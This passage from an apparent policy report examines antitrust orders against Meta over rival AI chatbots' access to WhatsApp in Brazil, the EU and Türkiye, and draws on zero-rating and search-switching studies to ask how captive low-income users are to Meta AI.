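Gomes also noted that Brazilian operators often don't count WhatsApp use against customers' data allowances, whereas a chatbot's own app uses up data. He thought it reasonable to expect people to prefer chatbots inside WhatsApp, and that preference gives them less reason to switch to another platform. The point took up only one paragraph of a long opinion, but it brought the price of data into a dispute mostly about companies.

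CADE had to act before it knew whether Meta had broken the law. Gomes drew on a note that Juliette Caminade wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, about when such orders make sense. Let p be the probability that the conduct is illegal, H the irreparable harm from allowing illegal conduct to continue, and L the irreparable harm from wrongly stopping legal conduct. An authority should step in when

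p × H > (1 − p) × L

If H is three times L, a probability above 25% is enough. CADE's tribunal thought L was small in this case because the order only kept in place the arrangements that Meta had run until January. CADE does not grant such orders routinely. Gomes's staff found 80 cases in which someone had requested one, and CADE had granted it in 26.

A federal court suspended the order in January at Meta's request, but reversed itself on 3 March. According to CADE (2026), the judge found that banning the competing chatbots would create an artificial monopoly for Meta AI inside WhatsApp. The next day, as CADE announced, the tribunal unanimously dismissed Meta's appeal.

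### Why Meta still charges in Brazil

When Meta readmitted rival assistants in Brazil, it charged their providers 6.25 US cents per message. This matched its price for marketing messages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*. At that rate, a user who asks five questions a day and gets one message in reply to each costs the provider about $9.40 a month in fees.

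In April CADE ruled that Meta had breached the order, because a high enough price can exclude competitors as effectively as a ban. It upheld the daily fine until Meta restored access without additional charges. Meta replied that the order stopped it from excluding chatbots but not from charging them, and that its fee was commercially reasonable.

Meta's own prices undermine the second claim. In September Meta (2026) put the price of delivering an ordinary business reply in Brazil at 0.68 cents, about a ninth of what it charged AI providers. It estimated that generating a reply with a simpler AI model costs a business about 2 cents. An airline's chatbot and a general-purpose assistant put much the same load on WhatsApp when they send messages of the same length, so delivery costs can't explain the difference in price. Charging per message already accounts for the far larger number of messages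 that assistants may send.

Yet Meta still listed charges for Brazil in October 2026, probably because CADE can't currently collect its fine. According to a company filing described in MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026), a federal court in São Paulo suspended the fine on 29 April and ordered the two sides into conciliation talks. CADE's demand for free access and Meta's charges can therefore both remain in place while the dispute continues.

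Even if it were in force, the fine would put little pressure on Meta. The company's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it takes in $50,000 roughly every eight seconds. Brazil may get stronger rules for large technology companies. The lower house of Congress has approved a bill on their economic conduct (Magalhães, 2026, *PL das big techs*), but it still needs the Senate's approval.

### The European Union and Türkiye

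The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. Its main theory was refusal of access, meaning that Meta had closed a system it had built for outside businesses and previously let AI companies use.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a dominant company that has never let competitors in generally has to do so only if they can't compete without access. An authority can more easily find an abuse when the company has withdrawn access it once gave. This helps ChatGPT, which was on WhatsApp for over a year, but it also gives the owner of the next popular app a reason never to let rival assistants in. Steptoe adds that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for large platforms, did not fit the case. It requires messaging services to connect with competing messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants.

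In March 2026, Meta offered to readmit rivals to WhatsApp for a fee. Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the free access that existed before 15 October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta had already dropped its European charges in May, so the order mainly prevents it from bringing them back.

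The Commission can fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Those maximums would be about $20 billion and $27 million a day on 2025 revenue. The maximum daily penalty is hundreds of times larger than Brazil's daily fine, which may help explain why access is free in Europe and not in Brazil.

Meta said it would appeal and, in a statement carried by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". That complaint was only partly fair in June, when no business paid for ordinary replies to customers. Since 1 October, Meta has charged other businesses for these replies. A bakery now pays to tell a customer its opening hours, while OpenAI could answer the same customer's homework questions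 on WhatsApp for free. Meta's own price change has therefore strengthened its complaint about free-riding.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. EU judges could still disagree. Steptoe notes that in 2001 they suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months, because they seriously doubted its legal reasoning.

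Türkiye's competition board made its order on 14 May 2026 and announced it in June. It is investigating whether Meta abused its dominance by integrating Meta AI into WhatsApp and by excluding other assistants. According to the Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026), Meta must admit other assistants on terms that don't make their work harder, either in practice or economically. This wording leaves little room for a fee like Brazil's. The announcement does not include Meta's defence. Meta admitted rival assistants that October, while the investigation continued.

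### Competition rather than beliefs

The authorities acted to protect competition between companies, and none of these orders requires Meta AI to change its answers. The Commission was worried about the structure of a growing market. Ribera said that citizens should choose their own assistant, but she also mentioned Europe's 6,700 AI start-ups and its strategic autonomy. In the Brazilian courts, CADE argued that Meta had a duty of neutrality, by which it meant that Meta should stop cutting off other companies' innovations, rather than treat opinions fairly as a broadcaster with such a duty must. Meta could therefore comply with every order while its assistant leaned heavily towards one side of an election, and having a perfectly balanced assistant would not prevent it from losing these cases.

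Because of this narrow aim, competition authorities don't have to decide which answers are fair. A government therefore has less opportunity to censor through these cases than through a duty of impartiality.

But an order helps only people in the country or bloc that issues it, because Meta admits rivals only where the law requires it to. To get such an order, a country needs a law against the abuse of dominance, an authority that can act quickly and a penalty large enough to matter to Meta. A company willing to bring a complaint also helps. Luzia and Zapia had a large Brazilian audience to defend, but few AI companies earn enough in Zimbabwe to pay for a legal fight there.

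African authorities have acted against Meta before. In 2021 South Africa's Competition Tribunal temporarily stopped it from removing GovChat, a service that connects citizens with government, from WhatsApp's business interface. Nigeria's competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024, largely over its handling of personal data. Zimbabwe belongs to COMESA, a bloc of 21 African countries with a shared competition authority, so it might not have to act alone.

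### Whether a second assistant would help

Letting rivals into WhatsApp gives people a real alternative only if the other assistants differ in ways that matter. Suppose four assistants each leave out an important view on 30 questions in 100. If their omissions were independent, all four would leave out the view on fewer than one question in 100, since 0.3⁴ is about 0.008. If they had all learned from the same text and made the same omissions, a person who consulted all four would still miss the view on 30 questions.

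Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. The Oversight Board found models from five companies less willing to criticise repressive governments, so a user could consult several assistants on that subject and find the same reluctance in each. Different brands may also share a model. Luzia, for example, has used OpenAI's models, so someone who compared it with ChatGPT could get much the same answer twice.

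A second assistant can help users catch mistakes even if it is similar to the first. If one gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a different answer from the other could prompt the user to ask a nurse. A company that expects users to compare answers also has more reason to fix errors and avoid an obvious political tilt. This could benefit even people who use only one assistant, if enough others compare.

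Language is a harder problem, because the orders require Meta to admit other assistants but do not require anyone to offer one in Shona. A company can enter a market with a product that only English readers can use, and companies are unlikely to spend heavily on languages whose speakers have little money.

The orders also don't require rivals to be free. A provider that pays Meta for each reply may limit free questions or charge for more of them. Even where access is free, as in Europe, the provider has to pay to run the model and may prefer customers who can buy a subscription. For the trader in Harare, a second assistant that allows three free questions a day is better than none, but she would probably keep using Meta AI for most things.

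### Five ways to create a choice

| Remedy | What a WhatsApp-only user would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen | A prompt to pick an assistant inside WhatsApp | Works only if Meta has admitted rivals |
| Open interface | Other assistants on her existing bundle | Providers may stay away |
| Several zero-rated assistants | Assistants outside WhatsApp at no data cost | The operator picks the list |
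| Public model | An assistant a public body could adapt to her language | The government may control its answers |
| General data allowance | Any assistant with a website, and other sources too | Someone has to pay for the data |

A choice screen asks people to pick a product instead of giving them a default. *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* proposed something similar in 2025, before Meta banned rivals. Users would choose which company's assistant answered when they used WhatsApp's AI features. The post also suggested encrypting chats with other assistants so that Meta could not read them or train its models on them. One of its authors, Todd Davies, disclosed that he had worked at Google until 2022. An alternative was to let people remove Meta AI, but a captive user who did so would have no assistant.

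An *open interface* lets any provider connect its assistant to WhatsApp, and the recent orders require this. It suits people whose data bundles cover only WhatsApp. But Meta AI keeps its button inside the app, and people have to find the other assistants and save them as contacts. An open interface also needs a rule on price, as Brazil's experience shows. A choice screen could make the other assistants easier to find, though how much it would change people's habits has to be judged from the evidence about defaults.

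An operator could instead zero-rate several assistants, as Beeline does in Uzbekistan. This takes the decision away from Meta but lets the operator leave out a competitor's product or one the government dislikes. It would be fairer if the operator published its conditions and admitted every assistant that met them. People still couldn't check an answer against a newspaper or a clinic's website unless the operator zero-rated those too.

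Public bodies can also build their own models. In 2025 Swiss universities and a national computing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Another country could adapt such a model for its own people, including speakers of languages that companies neglect. Someone would still have to pay to run it. A government that ran it could also bias its answers, so users would need protection from political interference.

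A public assistant would also need a way to reach people. Meta's terms allow businesses to use AI as an incidental part of a service, so a ministry could probably use it to answer questions about vaccination appointments. But where Meta has no duty to admit rivals, it could exclude a public assistant that answers general questions. The terms let Meta decide whether AI is incidental to a service.

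A *general data allowance* avoids this dependence on Meta because people can use it on any app or site. In December 2016, ten months after its tariff ban, TRAI recommended giving rural Indians about 100 megabytes a month from a fund for telecoms in underserved areas, but the government did not adopt the proposal. That much data would cover many typed questions on a simple website, though not much video. At the price per megabyte of Econet's XtraData bundle in Zimbabwe, it would cost about 10 cents a month per person, or $1.2 million a year for a million people. A provider would pay Meta about 90 times as much per user to send five one-message answers a day in Brazil.

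## How captive users are: evidence on access and switching

Bringing rival assistants into WhatsApp, or paying for people's data, helps most if many users have no other way to reach a second assistant. Some people can't afford to switch assistants, while others could but prefer the one they have or never get round to trying another. The best evidence on affordability comes from decade-old studies of zero-rated internet and two Brazilian surveys from 2025. Experiments with search engines help to separate preference from habit.

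### Facebook's claim that half of new users moved on

Free Basics was the largest test of whether people leave a free tier. Facebook's *One Year In* (2015), released a year after the service launched in Zambia, reported that more than half of the people who came online through it were paying for data within 30 days. If so, most of these new users soon had access to the whole internet.

Facebook did not explain how it calculated this figure, and its staff later applied it to different groups. In December 2015 Zuckerberg wrote that half of those who used Free Basics "to go online for the first time" paid for full access within 30 days (Fortune, 2015). Four months later a Facebook manager, Emeka Afigbo, applied the claim to all users of the service, according to The Register's *Half of Facebook's Free Basics users ditch the freebie web-lite service* (2016). The two versions differ greatly because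 someone who already bought data every month would count towards the second just by buying more.

Facebook would also have struggled to tell who was new. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Gillwald, Chair and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that many Africans own several SIM cards and swap between them. Operators record use by SIM card, so a person's first session on one card might come after years of using another. Nobody outside Facebook had verified the figure. Gillwald and colleagues still thought that many users moved on to paid data, because operators bore the cost of the free service and would otherwise have had little reason to continue it.

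But operators also offered Free Basics to take customers from each other. BuzzFeed News contacted Facebook's partner operators around the world, and none of those it spoke with could confirm the 30-day figure. In Panama, 30% of Digicel's subscribers used Free Basics, but most of them also used paid data in the same month and turned to the free service when their credit ran out. A manager at Korek, an Iraqi operator, helped hundreds of customers each week and could think of only one or two who used Free Basics without a normal data plan. Korek advertised the service only online, so few of its users were likely to be new to the internet.

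In Egypt the service stopped abruptly after about two months. A representative of the operator Etisalat told BuzzFeed News that few customers complained and that people went back to buying data. That suggests few people depended on the service, although those who had just lost their only internet connection might have been the least likely to visit a shop and complain.

### A survey of 8,000 mobile users

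*The Impacts of Emerging Mobile Data Services in Developing Countries* (2016), from the Alliance for Affordable Internet, reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of eight countries: Bangladesh, Colombia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. About 10% of respondents, or some 800 people, had used a zero-rated plan. Only 12% of those users had first gone online that way, though the share reached 22% in Peru.

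| What people who had used zero-rating were doing when surveyed | Share |
|---|---|
| Paying for data and no longer using a zero-rated plan | 28% |
| Paying for data and still using a zero-rated plan | 35% |
| Using only a zero-rated plan or public Wi-Fi | 37% |

The survey neither confirms nor refutes Facebook's claim about first-time users. It found that 63% of zero-rating users were paying for some kind of data, but even if all the newcomers were now paying, at least 51 of every 63 paying users had been online before they tried zero-rating. The survey also did not measure how quickly anyone had moved on to paid data, and it included only about 100 newcomers.

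At most 37% of zero-rating users had no paid plan and so could have been stuck with the free one, and some of those could reach the whole internet over public Wi-Fi. Among people who had started paying, 34% said their main reason was that they wanted sites or apps outside the free plan, which was the most common answer. Almost 15% had found the free plan too difficult to use.

More users may be captive to app bundles than to zero-rating. In the survey, 19% of respondents connected mainly through app bundles, which A4AI called service-specific plans and which cover only certain apps or sites, while 4% relied mainly on zero-rating. A4AI found that 53% of app-bundle users also used another type of connection, so 47% did not. If those percentages describe the people who mainly used app bundles, about 9% of all respondents (0.19 × 0.47) had no other connection. The same calculation for zero-rating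 gives 1%. Together, about one mobile internet user in ten would have depended entirely on a restricted connection.

The true share was probably higher. A4AI surveyed people who were already online by phone. They tended to be younger, richer and better educated than their compatriots, and were more often men. Respondents also filled in the questionnaire in a browser on their own phones, so a person with only a WhatsApp bundle that week might have been unable to open it.

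The World Wide Web Foundation, which led A4AI and campaigned for net neutrality, acknowledged that the study had not targeted the poorest users. The foundation's *The data packages users really want* (2016) argued that zero-rating would still be a minor route onto the internet even if the true share of newcomers were double what the study found. That is a reasonable judgement about zero-rating as a whole, but zero-rating could have mattered much more in some poor districts than the average suggests.

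### Who stayed inside the free tier

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported nearly 80 focus groups in India, Myanmar, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. India's regulator had banned zero-rating, but in the other six countries the groups found that people were not coming online through zero-rated services. Most users of these services could also reach the full internet and treated free data as one of several ways to save money.

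The exceptions were mostly poor or rural. Low-income participants in Peru and Rwanda did much of their browsing on zero-rated content, as did rural participants in Myanmar. People in Myanmar were more likely to go beyond the free tier if they knew they were on it, for example because photos and videos were missing. A person using an assistant inside WhatsApp may get no such clue, since the assistant will answer questions about almost anything.

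*Internet Use Barriers and User Strategies* (Chair, 2017) describes the African part of the research in more detail. That part had 409 participants in 41 groups in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, including new internet users and people who didn't use the internet. None of the new users had gone online because of Free Basics. Few participants knew about it, and many distrusted anything advertised as free.

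Participants stretched their money by keeping several SIM cards to catch promotions, buying Facebook-only or WhatsApp-only bundles, waiting for cheaper night-time data and looking for free Wi-Fi. One man in South Africa had changed operators that day to get free access. Chair concluded that subsidised data did not lock people into particular content, because they had other ways to get online.

Mozilla, summarising the same research programme, nevertheless described some Rwandans as trapped. The two accounts are compatible if these people mostly used free content but could occasionally reach the rest of the internet. Occasional access may be enough to use a different assistant when the question can wait. Participants in Kenya said they would let a bus go by and wait for one with Wi-Fi. That might work for a student who wants to ask ChatGPT about an essay, but not for a mother whose child has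 a fever at midnight.

Some participants had very little choice. A man in rural Kenya could afford about 20 US cents of internet a day, which he divided between Facebook and WhatsApp. People in rural Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa also had fewer networks to choose from, so a second SIM card was less useful to them. Focus groups can show that such people exist but not how many there are. Mobile data has become much cheaper in many countries since 2016, and none of these studies asked about AI.

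### When data runs out in Brazil

Cetic.br, a research centre that measures internet use in Brazil, has newer figures from interviews with 24,535 people aged 10 and over between March and August 2025. Its *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025) reports that 39% of people with a mobile phone, or about 64 million, had run out of data at least once in the previous three months. Of those, 41% could use only certain apps once their data ran out.

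Multiplying the two shares (0.39 × 0.41) gives about 16%. That means some 26 million phone owners were limited to certain apps at some point in a three-month period.

Running out of mobile data was much more common among poorer people. Brazilian researchers divide households into classes from A, the richest, to E. Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025) reports that 12% of phone owners in class A had run out of data, compared with 49% in classes D and E. If 41% of those who ran out in classes D and E could then use only certain apps, that would be about 20% of all phone owners in those classes.

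These people were not necessarily captive users, even for a day. Fixed broadband reached 76% of Brazilian households, so many people who ran out of mobile data could open another assistant at home. The published figures also don't show which apps still worked. WhatsApp is a likely one, because Brazilian operators often zero-rate it, as Gomes noted.

Still, the Brazilian figures show that a person can be captive for only part of the month. Someone whose data package lasts three weeks could use ChatGPT until it runs out, then have only the assistant in WhatsApp until she can buy more. A survey of "access to the internet" would count her as connected throughout. The 16% could also exclude people who buy only app bundles, since they may never have had general data to use up.

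### Two assistants on one phone

In August and September 2025, Cetic.br asked a separate online panel of 5,250 internet users aged 16 and over which AI tools they had used. Among those who go online only by phone, 38% had used Meta AI in WhatsApp, 36% had used ChatGPT, and 50% had used no AI tool (*Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada*).

The table does not give the share who had used both, but these three figures set limits on it. Take 100 phone-only users, of whom 50 had used some AI tool. If M is the set of people who had used Meta AI and C the set who had used ChatGPT, then

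|M and C| = |M| + |C| − |M or C| ≥ 38 + 36 − 50 = 24

At least 24 of the 50 AI users (48%) had therefore used both assistants. Between 2 and 14 (4% to 28%) had used Meta AI but not ChatGPT. The minimum is 2 because Meta AI had two more users than ChatGPT, and the maximum is 14 because 36 of the 50 had used ChatGPT. The same method gives similar limits for other groups.

| Internet users aged 16 and over | Used Meta AI | Used ChatGPT | Used no AI tool | AI users who used both | AI users who used Meta AI but not ChatGPT |
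|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone only | 38% | 36% | 50% | At least 48% | At most 28% |
| Phone and computer | 46% | 54% | 35% | At least 54% | At most 17% |
| Classes D and E | 42% | 42% | 42% | At least 45% | At most 28% |
| Everyone in the panel | 42% | 47% | 42% | At least 53% | At most 19% |

Rounding in Cetic.br's percentages could shift the limits by three or four points. Some people who had used Meta AI but not ChatGPT may also have used Gemini, as 21% of phone-only users had. So the share who had used only Meta AI could be well below 28%.

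Meta AI's place inside WhatsApp did not keep Brazilians from trying ChatGPT, its main rival. In the panel, 91% used WhatsApp every day, yet ChatGPT had more users than Meta AI. Even among phone-only users, at least 24 of the 38 who had used Meta AI (63%) had also used ChatGPT.

But some people who have used an assistant may not have regular access to it. A person might have tried ChatGPT once on a friend's Wi-Fi and be unable to open it on her own mobile data. The panel also predates Meta's exclusion of rival assistants in January 2026, so some of the 36% may have used ChatGPT only inside WhatsApp. Repeating the panel could show whether the share using both has fallen since the exclusion, even though Meta has readmitted rivals in Brazil for a fee.

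People may also misunderstand survey questions about AI, especially if they don't realise that a feature in a familiar app counts. Some people who use Meta AI, for example, may say they have never used an AI tool. *Measuring AI through Household Surveys* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, recommends testing how respondents understand such questions.

### Why two Brazilian surveys disagree about the poor

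In the online panel, 58% of internet users in classes D and E had used an AI tool, compared with only 16% in the household survey. The results were much closer for richer people, at 64% of classes A and B in the panel and 69% of class A in the household survey. The poorer people who joined the panel were probably unusual for their class.

The recruitment method makes this likely. Cetic.br's *Information Integrity 2025* (2026) explains that a market research company supplied the respondents, who receive incentives for answering surveys and complete the questionnaire online by themselves. A poor person who takes part must have a working connection, read well enough to complete a long form and feel comfortable with unfamiliar websites. She is also more likely than her neighbours to have tried an AI tool. The household interviewers, by contrast, read out questions in the homes of people who might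 never join a panel.

Cetic.br tries to correct the panel by giving more weight to types of people whom it under-represents, using the household survey as its guide. This works only if joining the panel has nothing to do with AI use among people who are otherwise alike. In symbols, where X stands for the characteristics used in the weighting, such as age, schooling and class, it requires that

P(joins the panel | X, uses AI) = P(joins the panel | X)

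Suppose two 50-year-old women in the same town have the same schooling and income, but one enjoys online surveys and the other uses her phone only to call her children. The panel can include the first woman and give her answers extra weight, but that does not make them more like the second woman's. Cetic.br warns that such samples may have selection biases.

Timing and wording may have added to the difference. The panel began in August, as the household interviews were ending, and AI use was growing quickly. The panel's question also named Meta AI in WhatsApp, which may have reminded people of a feature they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as AI. Neither explains well why the two surveys agreed closely among richer people.

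The household survey is therefore a better guide to how many poor Brazilians use AI, though only the panel has figures for particular assistants. Multiplying the survey's 16% who used AI by the panel's upper limit of 28% who used Meta AI without ChatGPT gives a little over 4% of internet users in classes D and E. The estimate is rough because people who find phones difficult are less likely to join a panel and probably less likely to try a second assistant. Even if every AI user in these classes had known only Meta AI, they would have been no more than 16% of the classes' internet users.

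So in 2025 most of the poorest Brazilians online used no AI assistant, and therefore did not depend on just one. That could change as AI spreads. Someone who has never downloaded an AI app may well first use an assistant in WhatsApp, and the next people to start using AI are likely to have less money and less experience with technology than current users. Brazil's figures are also weak evidence about WhatsApp-only users in Zimbabwe.

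### What it costs to move

Data is the most obvious switching cost for people with little money, who have to buy more whenever it runs out. Storage can also be an obstacle, since someone with a cheap phone may have to delete photos or another app to make room for a second assistant. Using the assistant through a website avoids the storage problem, if the person knows the website exists.

This knowledge is unevenly spread. In the Brazilian household survey, 65% of non-users of AI with only elementary education cited lack of skill as a reason. Mozilla's focus groups found that people generally kept to a few large websites and services, and that neither users nor non-users understood all that the internet could offer. Free general data may change little for such people unless someone also shows them how to use it. They need less new skill to use Meta AI because they already know how to send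 a WhatsApp message.

Even people with plenty of data may have no alternative that works in their language. Some participants in Myanmar, Peru and Rwanda told Mozilla's researchers that a lack of content and tools in their own language kept them offline.

Saved history makes switching harder the longer a person has used an assistant. Someone who occasionally asks about the weather loses almost nothing by switching, but a student with months of explanations and practice tests may have to start again. People who had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp faced this loss without choosing to switch.

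Out of habit, a person may not think of using another assistant even if she can afford one and knows how to use it. This is hard to detect in surveys, because someone who has used Meta AI every day for a year may call it her favourite whether or not she has compared it with anything.

### Habit and preference in search engines

The clearest evidence on habit comes from an American experiment with Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked whether so many people use Google because they prefer it, because they have never learned what Bing is like, or because they have left their browser's settings alone.

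Their model treats a person as switching only if she is paying attention and

perceived quality of the alternative − perceived quality of the default > switching cost

A person can therefore stay with a default she would happily leave, either because she never considers switching or because she underestimates the alternative. Asking people to choose makes them consider switching but doesn't correct their mistaken beliefs about the alternative.

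To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covered the 1,461 who kept it for two months. About 96% of them started as Google users, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to different groups.

| What the researchers asked Google users to do | What happened |
|---|---|
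| Choose a default search engine, with instructions for changing it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Use Bing for two weeks for $10, then choose again without payment | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Use Bing for two days for $10, with no reminder to switch back | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of their searches after two months |

When the researchers asked people to choose a search engine and showed them how to switch, almost nobody left Google, so forgetting to switch and the effort of switching can't explain most of Google's lead. But many people changed their minds after using Bing for two weeks. Of those who stayed with Bing and answered a later survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had grown used to it. They had originally preferred Google partly because they didn't know Bing.

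The two-day group shows the effect of inattention. Many of these people kept using Bing for weeks, although they received no further payment and could return to Google at any time. Of those asked why, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. A default can therefore keep people from returning to a product they know well and used until a few days earlier.

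Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users were persistently inattentive but that switching costs were negligible. They calculated that removing every obstacle to switching, including mistaken beliefs, would raise Bing's share of the market they studied from 11% to 24%. Google would still have most users, because most people preferred it. But for many the preference was weak. When Google users were offered $1 to use Bing for two weeks, Bing's share among them rose to 31%.

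This is a reason to expect little from a choice screen alone. The researchers estimated that showing one when people first install Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. If WhatsApp asked a person who had only ever used Meta AI to pick an assistant, she would probably pick Meta AI, but that would be poor evidence that she preferred it to ChatGPT.

The experiment is a limited guide to captive users. The participants were richer and better educated than American adults overall, and they used desktop computers, on which trying another search engine takes a few clicks. Allcott and colleagues warn that switching may be harder on phones. They found switching costs negligible, but a person with only a WhatsApp bundle would also have to pay for general data. People may also judge assistants differently from search engines, because an assistant usually writes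 the answer itself instead of returning links to many publishers.

The researchers also simulated a delayed choice, in which every browser would start with Bing and ask people to choose a search engine after they had used Bing for a while. Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points, and consumers would be about as well off as before. Making Bing the default without the later choice would cost the average consumer $73 a year, because many people who strongly preferred Google would fail to switch back. This suggests letting people use an alternative AI assistant for a while before asking which one they want.

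Many Brazilians who have only a phone already have some of that experience because they have used both Meta AI and ChatGPT. The trader in Harare may have had none since January 2026. If she could try a second assistant, she would need enough time to ask the questions she cares about in a language she uses.

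## What people see, and cannot check, inside free access

People who seldom get beyond a free tier depend on what its provider includes. Facebook's Free Basics, which was active in 63 countries in 2017, is the best-studied case because outsiders could open the app, list its sites and measure the connection. An assistant inside WhatsApp works differently, but users of either service can read a claim without being able to look up its source.

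### A technical audit of Free Basics

In *Inside the Walled Garden*, Sen, Ahmad and colleagues (2017) studied Free Basics by running two websites on it. One offered English and mathematics lessons, and the other collected headlines from outlets such as the BBC, CNN and Reuters. The researchers also used phones with local SIM cards in Pakistan and South Africa to compare free and paid connections.

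A website needed Facebook's approval to join, and usually had to be redesigned first. The technical rules excluded rich multimedia and JavaScript, the code that makes most modern pages interactive. These limits suited people with simple phones. Basic browsers sent 28% of all requests to the researchers' two sites, and 51% of requests from Pakistan. But about 40% of all requests came from modern smartphones with full browsers, and the owners of those phones lost features their phones could have handled.

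All traffic passed through at least two Facebook servers. A request from Pakistan normally went to Frankfurt and then to Sweden or Oregon before it reached the website, even if the website was in Mumbai. Requests from South Africa went through London first.

The free connection was also slow. In Pakistan, pages from the BBC, the cricket site Cricinfo and a local job site loaded at a median of 80 kilobits per second on Free Basics and 320 on a paid connection. To find out why, the researchers repeatedly downloaded a three-megabyte file through two Pakistani operators. Facebook's server appeared to cap the speed at 150 kilobits per second. The median speed at the phone was 120 with Telenor, so the file would take just over three minutes, but only 20 with Zong, so it would take 20 minutes. Zong probably slowed the traffic further. Paid downloads on the same SIM cards were 4 to 12 times faster.

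When the researchers presented their results at Facebook's headquarters, the operators' speed limits surprised the Free Basics team. A company can therefore run a free service without knowing how well it works for its users.

Slow connections matter less for an assistant that replies in text, because a two-kilobyte reply would take about a second even at Zong's speed.

### Languages and local content

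In spring 2017, testers from Global Voices used the app in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines, and judged it against shared benchmarks for usability, connection, language, content and privacy. They concluded that no version adequately served the languages of its country. Even in Pakistan and the Philippines, which each have many languages, the app came in only one local language.

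The testers found little material on local issues, many corporate services from the United States and Britain, and no email service. Facebook also collected metadata (records of people's activity) on everyone who used the app, even those who had not logged in to Facebook.

The app showed some sites on its first page and put the rest behind a button marked "more". O'Maley and Kak (2018), in *"Free Internet" and the Costs to Media Pluralism*, used the same tests to describe the available news. The first page typically had international outlets such as the BBC and ESPN, plus one to three national news sites, some of which only republished other outlets' work. Mexican users could find two Nigerian sites behind the button. Facebook did not make clear how it decided which sites to favour.

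Global Voices, which campaigns for an open internet, relied on a few testers' judgement to assess whether the content met people's needs. Its count of languages is firmer evidence. The content also varied by country. The Philippine version, for example, included several well-known national news outlets.

### What news outlets gained

O'Maley and Kak studied zero-rated news in India, Myanmar, the Philippines and Jamaica, partly by asking news organisations about their experience. Free Basics launched in Myanmar in June 2016 with one news outlet, 7Day Daily. The outlet's general manager said Facebook had approached several others, but that they lacked the technical expertise to maintain a light version of their sites. 7Day Daily gained only a few readers from Free Basics, and 80% of the referrals to its website still came from ordinary Facebook.

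The Philippine news site Rappler tried harder than most to make Free Basics work, running workshops in poor communities to show people how to use it. But very few people read full Rappler stories on Free Basics. Gemma Mendoza, who led Rappler's research and content strategy, blamed the stripped-down version of the site, which left out the video and other multimedia that made Rappler popular.

In India, some outlets objected although they were on the list. Times Internet, part of the group that publishes the Times of India, promised to withdraw if its direct competitors did too. The campaigner Nikhil Pahwa explained that few wanted to go first because an outlet that left while its competitor stayed would be at a clear disadvantage.

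Another worry is that governments will use free access to spread their own message. Jamaica's government had an opportunity to do this in June 2016, when it agreed with the two largest mobile networks to make more than 250 official websites free, including its news service. The news service did not advertise this and could not tell how many readers came through free access. O'Maley and Kak found no clear example in their research of a government using zero-rating to sway the public.

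These cases suggest that including news in a free tier did little to reach new readers. The evidence relies heavily on the outlets' own accounts and does not measure what readers learned or believed.

Free Basics, already unavailable in India, ended in Myanmar in September 2017, when the government and the state-owned operator stopped free-data programmes because they considered them discriminatory. In 2020 Facebook began testing a related app, Discover, in Peru. It gave people a small daily allowance for reading the text of any website, so it needed no approved list. Recent figures on how many people still use Free Basics are hard to find, and the audits describe the service as it was almost a decade ago.

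### A free headline and an article that costs data

Many Filipinos saw Rappler's stories without using Free Basics, because their operators zero-rated Facebook itself. They could read the headline of a shared story for free, but they needed paid data to open the article on Rappler's website. The free version of Facebook could also leave out photographs, so that users saw only the text of a post.

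People who have only the free version of Facebook cannot see whether an article supports its headline or search for another account of the same event, so a misleading headline is hard to correct. O'Maley and Kak reported concern in the Philippines that political actors were exploiting this limit to spread false stories, and Global Voices also warned that false news was harder to spot on the free version. Neither compared people who had only the free version with similar people who had data, so the effect on what Filipinos believed is unknown.

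The same problem arises in Brazil. Data-Pop Alliance's *The High Cost of "Free" Data* reports that zero-rating there mostly favours WhatsApp and Facebook. The coordinator of a Brazilian survey told Itabira Online that 64% of people with a mobile phone were on prepaid plans. Many of them, the coordinator said, had too little data to open the stories they received in a messaging app, so they saw only the title, subtitle and photograph.

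*Porque é necessário mudar o modelo de provimento de acesso à internet*, a campaign leaflet by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, reports that 30% of people in classes C, D and E had at some point not looked into fake news because their internet had run out. This much-repeated figure comes from a survey by the consumer group Idec and the research company Locomotiva. The leaflet gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and the coalition was campaigning against data caps and zero-rating, so the figure needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

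Cetic.br found a much smaller share in its 2025 online panel. It asked people who do not always check information why they don't.

| Reason for not checking | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Forget to check | 36% |
| Have no time | 33% |
| Are not interested | 33% |
| Are sure the information is true | 31% |
| Do not know how to check | 17% |
| Have no internet access or do not want to use up their data | 8% |

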